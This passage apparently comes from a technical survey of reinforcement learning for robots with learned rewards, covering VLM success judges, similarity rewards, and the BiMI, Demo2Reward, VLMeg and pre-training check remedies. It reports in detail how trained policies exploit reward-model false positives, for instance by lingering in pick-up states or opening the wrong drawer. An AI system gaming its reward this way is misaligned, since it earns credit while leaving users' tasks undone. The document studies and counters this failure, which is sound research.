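To separate the effect of false positives from such complications, Huang and colleagues replaced the similarity model with simulated rewards based on the player's actual position in the game. They trained agents on three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and averaged the results over five runs. Most agents also received RND, an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The speed column shows the number of successes throughout training relative to the number of episodes.

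| Reward for following instructions | Exploration bonus | Reached the exit | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% | All runs failed |
| None | Yes | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct | No | 100% | 0.287 |
| Correct | Yes | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small rewards for coming near a target | Yes | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Later steps rewarded out of order | Yes | 16.7% | 0.051 |

Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only the exploration bonus as the extreme case of missed successes, since it never receives an instruction reward. This agent reached the exit in every run. Adding small rewards near the targets cut the success rate to 73.3%, and the agents often ended up in dead ends, such as at the bottom of a cliff.

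Rewarding steps out of order did the most damage. The agents fixated on the last instruction, to walk left to the door, and never fetched the key that opens it. The best policy under this reward was still a good one, since completing every step in the right order would have earned the maximum total, but training got stuck long before finding it.

A second test made the amounts of the two types of error more similar. One version of the reward left out a percentage of the correct rewards, and the other added rewards of 0.1, a tenth of the correct size, to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The added rewards lowered the final score more than the missing ones did.

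A theoretical argument also supports this difference. It treats the instruction reward as an estimate of how much reward the agent can still collect from a given state. A known bound limits the error when missed successes make this estimate too low. The bound no longer holds when false positives make the estimate too high, and the error can then grow because a policy led to one overrated state may go on to find others. The argument does not show how much harm any particular false positive will do.

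The table also shows that missed successes do little harm only if the policy has something else to learn from, such as the exploration bonus. Without that bonus, an agent with no instruction reward never reached the exit.

### Paying once, and paying less for common rewards

Huang and colleagues proposed a reward called BiMI (binary mutual information), which accepts more missed successes in return for fewer false positives. It has the form

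r = max(1[match ≥ q] − p, 0)

where the bracket is 1 if the similarity between the agent's recent play and the instruction reaches the threshold q, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set q using known correct examples, with the aim that at least 90% of them pass. The agent gets the reward only once per instruction, so it can't build up a total from many weak matches.

The term p is that instruction's share of all the matches in the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" accounts for 60% of them, its reward is only 0.4, while the reward for an instruction that accounts for 5% is 0.95. An instruction that the model seems to match everywhere therefore loses most of its reward. This is a simplified form of mutual information, which measures how much the agent's behaviour reveals about which instruction it is carrying out.

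The next table gives the resulting scores, which combine an agent's success rates on all the subtasks of a game. Scores are comparable only within a column. DEIR is an exploration bonus similar to RND.

| Added to PPO | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
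| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid and removed most of the reward for falling off cliffs in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, it lowered the scores with both rewards. Agents there must eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and the p term cuts the reward for those repeated actions. With the one-time threshold alone, the Crafter scores rose slightly, to 10.7 and 11.1.

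The combination of BiMI and DEIR beat DEIR alone by more than 50% in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minigrid the difference was within the variation between runs, and in Crafter the combination did worse than plain PPO. Removing false positives made the similarity reward much less harmful, but the reward clearly helped an agent that already had a good exploration bonus in only one of the three games.

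## Success judges that reward a robot before the task is done

A similarity reward never marks the point at which a task is complete. A success judge does. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used a typical one, which works as follows:

1. The prompt tells a VLM that it is an expert roboticist who has to decide whether a robot completed a task.
2. The VLM receives five frames, evenly spaced over the attempt so far, and a description such as "Pick up a nut and place it onto a peg".
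3. It outputs a single character, 1 for complete or 0 for not complete, and this number becomes the reward.

The success judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available VLM with 8 billion parameters. It often output 1 (success) while the robot was still picking up the object.

This mistake is easy to make because, in a 224-by-224-pixel image, a can held just above a bin looks much like a can lying in it. The can, bin and gripper are close together in both cases, and only a narrow gap or a closed gripper distinguishes the two. The difference between a nut halfway down a peg and a fully seated one is even smaller.

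On two simulated tasks, Gumbsch and colleagues tried to improve the judge by showing it the full video, asking it for a written explanation, adding a video of a successful attempt, and using a VLM four times as large. None of these changes clearly improved the policies trained on the judge's output, and most made them worse. The researchers suspect that longer inputs make success harder for the VLM to judge.

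### Scores for things that didn't happen

Lee and colleagues show similar errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data and designed partly to estimate progress. The model graded videos of a real robot arm on a scale from 1 to 5. In one attempt to open a drawer, the gripper slid off to the side and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave it a 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer and the model gave it a 2. The model also gave a 5 to an attempt to put a toy monkey on a towel, although the last frame shows the monkey held above the towel.

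The researchers then asked the model to describe the videos. It named the objects correctly, but it described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling back in the first video, and the gripper lowering the monkey onto the towel in the third. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model fills in the usual course of such a task from partial evidence. The descriptions and scores came from separate queries, so the descriptions don't prove that the same mistake produced the scores.

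Training labels can also make a judge somewhat lenient towards held objects. Under the guidelines for labelling RoboReward's training data, releasing the gripper may count as a minor requirement, so a robot that has put a toy in the right place but is still holding it can earn 4 out of 5. A policy trained on these grades would then gain at most one more point by letting go.

Lee and colleagues also trained policies on both models' grades. They started with a WidowX robot arm running a policy pretrained on demonstrations, and the RL algorithm adjusted the random noise that this policy turns into movements. Each attempt received a single reward at the end. Training lasted 6,000 steps per task, or at least 86 attempts, and the table gives success rates over 20 test trials.

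| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

A policy that had learned to hold the monkey above the towel would explain the 10%, but so would a judge that often missed real successes, as it did with the opened drawer. The three scored videos are Grade C evidence because each shows an error on a single rollout. Lee and colleagues say the judge also made such errors during RL training. That could raise the case to Grade B at most, because they don't show the policy moving towards the attempts that the judge wrongly passed.

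In offline tests on the researchers' benchmark of 2,831 graded attempts, RoboReward 8B was off by 0.67 grades on average and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91, ranking them first and eleventh of 22 models. This average counts grades that are too high and too low equally. If the task is to open a drawer, giving a closed drawer a 5 and an open one a 1 are both errors of four grades, but a policy can exploit only the first.

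### More reward and no success

Gumbsch and colleagues documented exploitation more directly on Assemble-Nut, a task in the simulated benchmark MetaWorld where a robot arm must place a nut on a peg. They queried the judge at every time step and trained a policy only on its output. Over five training runs, the judge's reward rose, but the simulator never registered a success.

True success stayed at zero, so all of the reward went to unfinished states, and any rise in reward was a rise in false positives. This is Grade A evidence. The task was also learnable, since policies trained on the simulator's own success signal peaked at roughly 60 to 80% across four MetaWorld tasks, including this one, in separate runs that gave a reward only at the end of each attempt. The paper doesn't describe what the exploiting policy did. Since the judge accepted frames from the pick-up as successes, the policy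 may have learned to lift the nut and hold it.

On clips cut from three successful demonstrations, the judge accepted only 5.3% of those that ended before the task was complete. This low error rate gave little warning of the problem because it was an average over whole demonstrations, while a policy can choose where to spend its time. If most of the errors fall in one short phase, such as the pick-up, the policy can stay in that phase and keep collecting rewards.

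The same judge accepted just 0.6% of the clips that ended with the nut on the peg. This makes t smaller than f in the first section's formula for average reward, f + (t − f)p. If the rates from the demonstrations also held for its attempts, finishing the task would lower the policy's average reward, from 0.053 if it never succeeded to 0.006 if it always did.

Querying the judge only at the end of an attempt removes the reward for lingering, but a policy can still end the attempt in a state that the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose a judge always accepts a can held over its bin, and a robot that tries to place the can drops it outside the bin 30% of the time. The robot then gets a reward of 1 per attempt for holding the can and an average of 0.7 for trying to place it, so training can favor holding the can over finishing the task.

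### Rewriting the question

The remedy that Gumbsch and colleagues propose, Demo2Reward, searches for a better task description before the policy starts training.

1. A person supplies 3 to 10 successful demonstrations and labels the frames in which the task is complete.
2. The system cuts each demonstration at every time step, so a demonstration of 100 steps yields 100 clips, most of them unfinished.
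3. The judge scores all the clips using the current description.
4. A second VLM receives a labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five clips that it got wrong, and writes a new description.
5. The system keeps the new description if it improves the objective, and repeats the last two steps 100 times.

The objective is

TNR + 0.01 · TPR

where TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The small weight makes false positives very expensive. A judge that accepts every finished clip and 1% of the unfinished ones scores 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, the same as a judge that rejects everything.

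The search can therefore get stuck on a description that leads the judge to answer 0 every time, and Gumbsch and colleagues found that it rarely recovers. They ran ten searches per task and kept the best result. The table shows how the judge's answers changed on four tasks.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can (put a can in its container) | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
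| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Stick-Pull (pull a box with a stick) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| NutAssembly-Square (fit a square nut on a square peg) | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

On PickPlace-Can the objective rose from 0.749 to about 1.007. The new description requires the can to sit fully and stably in a compartment, with the gripper motionless and clear of it. Under the new description for NutAssembly-Square, the judge must reject a nut that floats above the peg, is only partly inserted or is still touching the gripper. The original judge had the opposite problem on Stick-Pull, where it rejected every clip and so gave the policy no reward to exploit or learn from.

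The zeros in the table come from the same clips that the search used to choose the descriptions, so they don't show how the judge treats new attempts. All the unfinished clips come from attempts that later succeeded, and none shows a can dropped beside the container, a mistake that a policy will make during training. Some descriptions also depend on details of the demonstrations. Two of the three that the search found for Box-Close, where the robot has to put a lid on a box, require the whole box to be off the table.

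Even so, policies trained with the new descriptions succeeded more often than those trained with the originals on two tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, PickPlace-Can and NutAssembly-Square. They did so on NutAssembly-Square even though the judge now recognised only one finished clip in fifteen. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that missed successes do less harm than false positives if the policy has something else to learn from. Here, it had an imitation policy trained on demonstrations.

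Gumbsch and colleagues compared Demo2Reward with four other learned rewards on the four MetaWorld tasks, with ten runs each. The others were the judge with its original description, RoboReward, RoboCLIP, and GVL, which has a VLM estimate the percentage of the task completed. Of these four, only the original judge and GVL produced success rates above zero, and only on some tasks. Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40 percentage points and came close to the simulator's signal on Coffee-Push, where the robot pushes a mug under a coffee machine.

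RoboReward failed here, unlike on the WidowX arm. Gumbsch and colleagues tried scaling its grades in three ways, but none worked. They suspect that a model trained on videos of real robots transfers poorly to simulated images. They also suggest that false positives held back the learned rewards in general. But they report only true success in the comparison, so outside the Assemble-Nut demonstration, the results don't show whether policies exploited a reward or learned poorly from it.

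The method was also tested on a real Franka arm that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the policy trained with the new description was, averaged over three runs, 20 percentage points ahead of the one trained with the original and level with one trained on a hand-written success check.

The hand-written check passes only if the end of the arm is within 2.5 centimetres of a target horizontally and 3.5 centimetres vertically. It is therefore independent of the VLM, but it is a weak test for this failure because a lid held slightly above the pot can pass. Under the new description, the judge should reject a lid that the gripper still holds.

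Demo2Reward changes only the wording of the description. The VLM's weights stay frozen throughout, and the new description stays fixed once policy training starts. If the policy later finds a state that the demonstrations didn't cover and the judge wrongly accepts it, Demo2Reward can't correct the error, whereas VICE's classifier updates would. However, Demo2Reward adds no computation during policy training and needs labels for only a few demonstrations. Each search takes 1.5 to 4 hours, and the searches can run in parallel.

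### Requiring a more confident yes

Before a VLM answers, it computes a probability for each possible next word, and a developer can use that probability instead of the answer itself. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, accept an attempt only if

P("yes") > 0.8

They fine-tuned a smaller version of Qwen3-VL on labelled attempts by a real robot, then tested it on 40 attempts they had labelled by hand. The model's direct answers gave the following results.

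| Label by a person | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 |

The judge accepted 44% of the failures, and about a third of the attempts it accepted were failures. Guo and colleagues report that the 0.8 threshold greatly reduced false positives. A stricter threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so it can't recover any of the seven successes the judge missed and may make the judge miss more.

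In VLAW, the policy practises inside a world model, a network that generates video of what the robot's cameras would show after each action. The judge sorts 500 generated attempts per task, and the policy trains to imitate the ones it accepts, including any failures accepted by mistake, together with real successes. If the judge had used direct answers and its error rates on the 40 labelled attempts had carried over, roughly one in three of the generated attempts it accepted would have shown a failure.

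The world model can also generate a video of success from actions that failed in reality. Guo and colleagues replayed the actions from 20 failed real interactions in a world model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations, and it showed 11 of them succeeding. After further training on the policy's own attempts, the model showed only one succeeding. A perfect judge would have accepted all of these false successes, because the generated videos showed the task being done.

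After two rounds, average success on five real tasks, including stacking blocks and drawing a circle, rose from 46% to 87%. A policy that imitated only real successes reached 75%. The policy clearly wasn't learning mainly from failures, but Guo and colleagues didn't train one without the threshold, so how much the threshold contributed is unknown. Two rounds of imitation also give a policy much less opportunity to find the judge's remaining errors than thousands of RL steps would.

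### Showing the judge a finished example

A VLM may also answer wrongly because nothing in its input shows what the finished task looks like. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated tap-closing task. The VLM classified 42% of the test cases correctly without a reference image and all of them with one.

The VLM's accuracy also depended on the arm's position. It made no errors when the arm was close to where an expert's would be, but when the arm was far from there, it accepted 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures. At those rates, t equals f in the earlier formula, so the average reward would be 0.2 whether the policy always succeeded or never did.

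VLMeg is designed to query the VLM only where it is reliable. A video generator, fine-tuned on three to five expert videos, uses the first camera image of each attempt to produce a video of the task being done successfully. A small network compares the robot's camera images with the later frames of that video. If no image reaches a similarity of 0.95, the system doesn't query the VLM and the attempt gets no success reward. Otherwise, the VLM receives the most similar image, the first image of the attempt and the last generated frame, and decides whether the task is complete.

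On three tasks, this selection gave more accurate verdicts than judging the last image of every attempt, with fewer queries. But because the system picks the best-looking image from the whole attempt, one misleading image could earn a reward even if the object later slips away. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this risk. The ANY objective in the VICE experiments had the same weakness.

VLMeg also rewards the policy at each step for following the generated video. Liu and colleagues note that, without the VLM's verdict, this movement reward can be high for an arm that copies the expert's movements but never completes the task. When they compared the rewards of individual attempts, the movement reward hardly separated successes from failures with similar motions, whereas the VLM did. This is Grade C evidence about the movement reward because it doesn't show such failures becoming more common.

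### Exploited or only taught poorly?

Liu and colleagues compared VLMeg with five other rewards on 12 MetaWorld tasks, training the policies from scratch. The five were RoboReward, Robometer, VLAC, Robo-Dopamine and a version of Robo-Dopamine fine-tuned on the same expert videos. VLAC and Robo-Dopamine estimate progress between two frames and add up the estimates over an attempt. VLMeg led on all 12 tasks. Several of the others did fairly well on tasks that need little precision, such as closing a door or a drawer.

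The comparison gives the policies' success rates without the rewards they earned, so it doesn't show that any of the five rewards rose while the task remained undone. It supports only the weaker conclusion that the policies learned poorly from these rewards in this setting. A reward that hardly varied across an untrained policy's clumsy movements would lead to the same low success rates.

VLMeg's lead over the five rewards doesn't isolate the effect of asking for a yes or no instead of a progress score, because VLMeg had other advantages. It was the only method with the extra reward for following a generated video, and policies trained without that reward learned much more slowly. It also used GPT-5.5 as its judge, and replacing GPT-5.5 with an open 8-billion-parameter model lowered success on every task tested.

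The same paper comes closer to showing exploitation in its tests on a real Franka arm, which had to close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack a cube. Liu and colleagues report that RoboReward had trouble telling near-successes from successes, that the policy's success rate failed to improve reliably, and that people had to keep stepping in to guide the robot. This is Grade B evidence at most, because they don't report how many near-successes RoboReward accepted, and the frequent human guidance makes it hard to tell which behaviour the reward encouraged.

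## Policies that act on the wrong object

In a wrong-object failure, the policy performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name. For example, a robot told to open the middle drawer opens the top one, finishing a different task. The video shows the gripper closing on a handle, the arm pulling back and a drawer sliding open, just as it would in a success. A reward model can reject the attempt only if it links the word "middle" to one particular drawer.

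### False successes at a dish rack

In the real-robot comparison by Liang and colleagues, a Franka arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The starting policy, pretrained on demonstrations, succeeded in 20% of attempts. RL then steered it for 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, which raised success to 55% with RoboReward and 85% with Robometer.

At each step, the policy received a reward of −1 plus the reward model's progress estimate, a number between 0 and 1. If Robometer's success probability passed 0.6, or RoboReward gave its top grade of 5, the system recorded a success, dropped the −1 for that step and stopped the attempt. Otherwise the attempt ran for 240 steps.

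Under these rules, a policy can avoid a large penalty by triggering a false success. If the progress estimate averages 0.5, an attempt that runs to the end receives a total reward of about −120, while one that triggers a false success after 60 steps receives about −30. Picking up the wrong object quickly can therefore earn more reward than a slow, careful attempt at the right one.

During training, RoboReward's success verdicts included 6 true positives and 45 false positives, while Robometer's included 18 true positives and no false ones. Liang and colleagues attribute RoboReward's false positives to its tendency to give 5 out of 5 when the arm handled something other than the bowl. They don't break the 45 down by type of error or stage of training, so the counts don't show whether wrong-object attempts became more common. The two models' counts also come from different policies, since each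 reward model was used to train its own.

Success with RoboReward still rose from 20% to 55%, although nearly nine in ten of the attempts it accepted were failures. The progress scores within each attempt may have helped. The rising success rate gave little indication of how many failures the reward model was accepting.

In a longer test, the arm had to put corn in a pot in the dish rack and then put the lid on. The penalty was 2 per step until the system accepted the corn as placed and 1 per step afterwards, so the policy gained by reaching the lid stage sooner. The starting policy tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often graded this 5 out of 5, which let the attempt move on to the lid. After training, the policy often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack, and success stayed at 20%. With Robometer, which rarely accepted misplaced corn, success rose to 70%.

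In the corn task, the robot moved the right object to the wrong place, but the reward error is similar. The corn and bowl tasks both provide Grade B evidence. Liang and colleagues describe what the trained policy did but don't report how often the starting policy did the same.

### Training on Robometer to open a drawer

Robometer gave no false positives on one task, but it did give some on a cabinet with several drawers. In *CriticHack*, an October 2026 preprint, Luo and colleagues trained policies with rewards from a frozen copy of Robometer and found that it rewarded wrong-object failures too.

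They used diffusion policies, which start from random noise and turn it into a short series of movements by removing the noise in steps. The simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. After each attempt, the simulator's joint readings determined the outcome:

- **Success:** the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.
- **Wrong-object failure:** the task fails, and the upper drawer ends more than 20 mm further open than it started.
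- **Other failure:** everything else, such as an attempt that moves no drawer.

Robometer received eight camera frames and the instruction, but no joint readings. The only reward for each attempt was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame. The control runs instead used a completion reward, calculated as the distance the middle drawer was open at the end divided by 54 mm and capped at 1.

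The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed with training, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Reward | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
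| Robometer with step penalty and early stopping | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| Completion reward | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

All three learned rewards raised both success and wrong-object failures, while the completion reward raised only success. The researchers later repeated the comparison with three more runs each for Robometer and the completion reward. Wrong-object failures rose by 7.4 to 13.5 points in the eight Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the eight completion runs. Robometer's average score also rose. This is Grade A evidence because it has an independent measure and a control that differs only in the reward.

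The count of wrong-object failures excludes attempts that open both drawers, because those count as successes. The researchers therefore also counted every attempt that pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open. The share of such attempts rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and 5.0 percentage points with the completion reward.

The third row of the table uses the same kind of reward as the bowl task. In a separate set of drawer attempts, Robometer's success probability passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also passed 0.6 earlier on average, at step 236 of 300 in the failures and step 295 in the successes, so opening the wrong drawer stopped the step penalty sooner.

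The effect was smaller for a second starting policy on another cabinet layout. Luo and colleagues call this policy the warm start because it had already trained on RoboReward and Robometer scores. It began with 23.0% success and 16.6% wrong-object failures. Robometer training raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Training with a version of the completion reward given at each step raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6.

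The researchers compared outcomes from the same 512 starting situations before and after the warm start's Robometer training. Across five runs, 302 other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Another 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Most of the new wrong-object failures therefore came from attempts that had previously achieved little, which explains how the success and wrong-object failure rates could both rise.

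### On a real robot

Luo and colleagues also tested the simulation-trained policies, without further training, on a Franka arm in front of a cabinet built to match the simulated one. They ran 120 trials each for the starting policy and for three policies per reward, counting 6 cm of opening as success.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
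| Trained on the completion reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two rewards differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. All three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any completion policy. This behavior clearly carried over from simulation, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a policy were trained on Robometer's scores for real camera images.

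### Why Robometer's accuracy looked good

Robometer separated successes from failures well on the starting policy's attempts, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of .850. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives .5.

For successes and wrong-object failures alone, Robometer's AUROC was .539, close to guessing. The overall figure hid this because it is an average weighted by how common each type of failure is:

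AUROC(all failures) = λ · AUROC(wrong-object) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(other)

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy failed 424 times, 72 of them on the wrong drawer, so λ is about .17. Robometer's AUROC was .539 against those 72 failures and .914 against the other 352, so its overall AUROC was .17 × .539 + .83 × .914, or about .85. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been about .76.

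With the warm start, Robometer was worse than guessing at telling successes from wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues used it to score 20,992 attempts from the warm-started policy and the policies trained from it. The AUROC for successes was .813 against all failures but .372 against wrong-object failures. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 had opened the wrong drawer.

The researchers then changed only the instruction and scored stored videos again. The table gives Robometer's average scores.

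| Instruction | Attempts that opened the middle drawer | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | .679 | .619 |
| "open the top drawer" | .747 | .602 |
| "pick up the cup" | .012 | .017 |

Robometer's scores fell sharply when the instruction named another action but hardly changed when it named another drawer. Attempts that opened the middle drawer even scored higher when the instruction was to open the top one. Robometer evidently responds to the type of task but not to which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward had the same problem: when the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave an average of 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one.

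This may also explain why an earlier offline test did not reveal the weakness. Liang and colleagues showed Robometer pairs of videos of different tasks, and it picked the one that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. A model can do well on such pairs by recognising the type of action. Robometer's negative examples are videos paired with mismatched instructions. Luo and colleagues recommend harder ones, in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

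### How the penalty for drifting determines what grows

To explain why wrong-object failures increase even when successes score slightly higher, Luo and colleagues use the earlier formula for training with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. It gives the policy that maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r] is the average reward of policy π, with π₀ and β as before. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ in the rollouts they produce:

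KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(τ) · log(π(τ) / π₀(τ))

The sum runs over all possible rollouts τ. It is 0 when the policies are identical and grows as they diverge.

The formula follows in two steps. First, write the reweighted starting policy as

π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

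The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is at most 0 and reaches 0 only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the best policy.

For the drawer, Robometer's average score was .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-object failures and .32 over all 512 attempts. Given the number of attempts of each type, these averages imply an average of about .18 for other failures. The next table applies the formula with β = 0.5, treating all attempts of the same type as having the same score.

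| Outcome | Share before | Average score | exp(score/0.5) | Share × factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | .64 | 3.60 | .62 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | .61 | 3.39 | .48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | .18 | 1.43 | .99 | 47% |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 2.08. Successes have the highest score, but the share of wrong-object failures grows almost as fast, because both gain share from the large group of low-scoring failures. When the penalty is strong enough that the policy changes only a little, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the average over all attempts. Wrong-object failures scored .29 above that average. To keep them from becoming more common, a reward model has to score them below the average attempt, not just below successes.

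Scores vary within each type of outcome, and the exponential gives extra weight to the highest ones. Luo and colleagues therefore reweighted the 512 attempts individually and chose β so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. In the eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2.

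The formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. For one control reward trained from the warm start, it predicted that success would rise by 33 points, but success rose by 16. Real training also produces new behaviour, and the drawer runs limited the size of each PPO update instead of applying this exact penalty.

### When success falls as well

Under a weak penalty, the policy moves further from its starting point and the other failures nearly disappear. That leaves mostly successes and wrong-object failures, so it now matters which of the two scores higher. The table below applies the same simplified formula to both starting policies. For the warm start, successes scored .63 on average and wrong-object failures .70, which implies about .13 for other failures.

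| Starting policy and outcome | Before | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only: success | 17% | 30% | 61% | 85% |
| Demonstrations only: wrong-object | 14% | 23% | 37% | 15% |
| Warm start: success | 23% | 36% | 41% | 4% |
| Warm start: wrong-object | 17% | 30% | 59% | 96% |

These figures are illustrative, because a policy under such a weak penalty would concentrate on the highest-scoring individual attempts rather than on a type of outcome. But the warm-start rows show how a success rate can rise at first and then collapse under the same reward.

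Luo and colleagues observed such a collapse in a more restricted experiment. They froze the diffusion policy and trained only the choice among 24 fixed starting noise sequences, so training could put most of the probability on the few that scored highest. In two GRPO runs, the average Robometer score rose from .30 to .79 and from .36 to .78. Out of 64 test attempts, successes fell from 12 to 4 in one run and from 10 to 4 in the other, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Policies trained on completion succeeded 54 and 58 times, so the 24 sequences were sufficient for a high success rate.

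The restricted experiments also included LIV, the image-text similarity model, and a task in which the robot stacks a cube. With a blue cube as the wrong object, training on LIV's similarity score lowered success in all four runs, in one case from 20 to 6 out of 64. The score rose by less than 0.01 in each run, so a tiny increase in reward can come with a large change in behaviour.

Wrong-object failures rose reliably in only 11 of the 20 restricted runs. These included all five runs that used Robometer on the drawer but none of the six that used LIV on it. The researchers could apply the formula to 26 combinations of run and test, and across these its predictions had a rank correlation of .89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures.

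### Predictions for stacked cubes

Luo and colleagues also used cube stacking for a test they set up before training. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. Its starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. The policy mostly chose a cube by position, so when the cubes were swapped, it usually stacked the other one.

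A policy like this can't easily favour the red cube wherever it stands, but it can learn to reach for one position more often. Whether it learns to stack the decoy therefore depends mainly on how that scores against stacking the target, rather than against stacking nothing. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position. With a near-red decoy there, wrong stacks averaged .67 and correct ones .55, so the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase. They predicted no increase when the two cubes were swapped, or when the policy trained on near-red and blue decoys together.

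All three predictions held. In the arrangement flagged as a problem, training with Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, while a reward for stacking the correct cube eliminated them. In the other two arrangements, training with the same frozen Robometer model cut wrong-object stacks from 18% to 0%, and success reached 88% and 84%.

### Checking a reward model before training

Luo and colleagues turned this rule into a check that a developer can run before training a policy.

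1. Run the starting policy once on the test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

Each check used 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label the videos by hand if there is no simulator. A single training run used 5,040. The next table gives the results of all nine studies. The comparison score is averaged over all attempts for the drawer and over correct stacks for the cubes. "Re-rendered" refers to the proposed repair.

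| Study | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Prediction | Wrong-object rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | .61 | .32 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | Rise | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer with step penalty | .70 | .63 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, warm start | .70 | .34 | Rise | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | .19 | .27 | No rise | 14% → 16% |
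| Cubes, near-red decoy in second position | .67 | .55 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Cubes, near-red decoy in first position | .52 | .73 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Cubes, near-red and blue decoys | about .45 | .67 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Cubes, re-rendered Robometer | .01 | .55 | No rise | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions were correct, counting the drawer's change from 14% to 16% as no rise because the completion reward produced the same change. The researchers made seven before training and added the two for plain Robometer on the drawer afterwards.

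The check was right in all nine studies, which is a strong result, but they are not nine independent tests. They cover two tasks and three starting policies, and eight of them use some form of Robometer. The check also depends on choosing the right comparison. For the near-red decoy in the first position, the average over all attempts was .34. If the researchers had used that figure, as they did for the drawer, the check would have predicted a rise in wrong stacks, which in fact disappeared. They had good reason to compare with correct stacks instead, because they had measured how the starting policy chose between positions. On a new task, a developer would have to work this out first.

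The check also covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already makes. Training may discover others.

### Putting the other objects back

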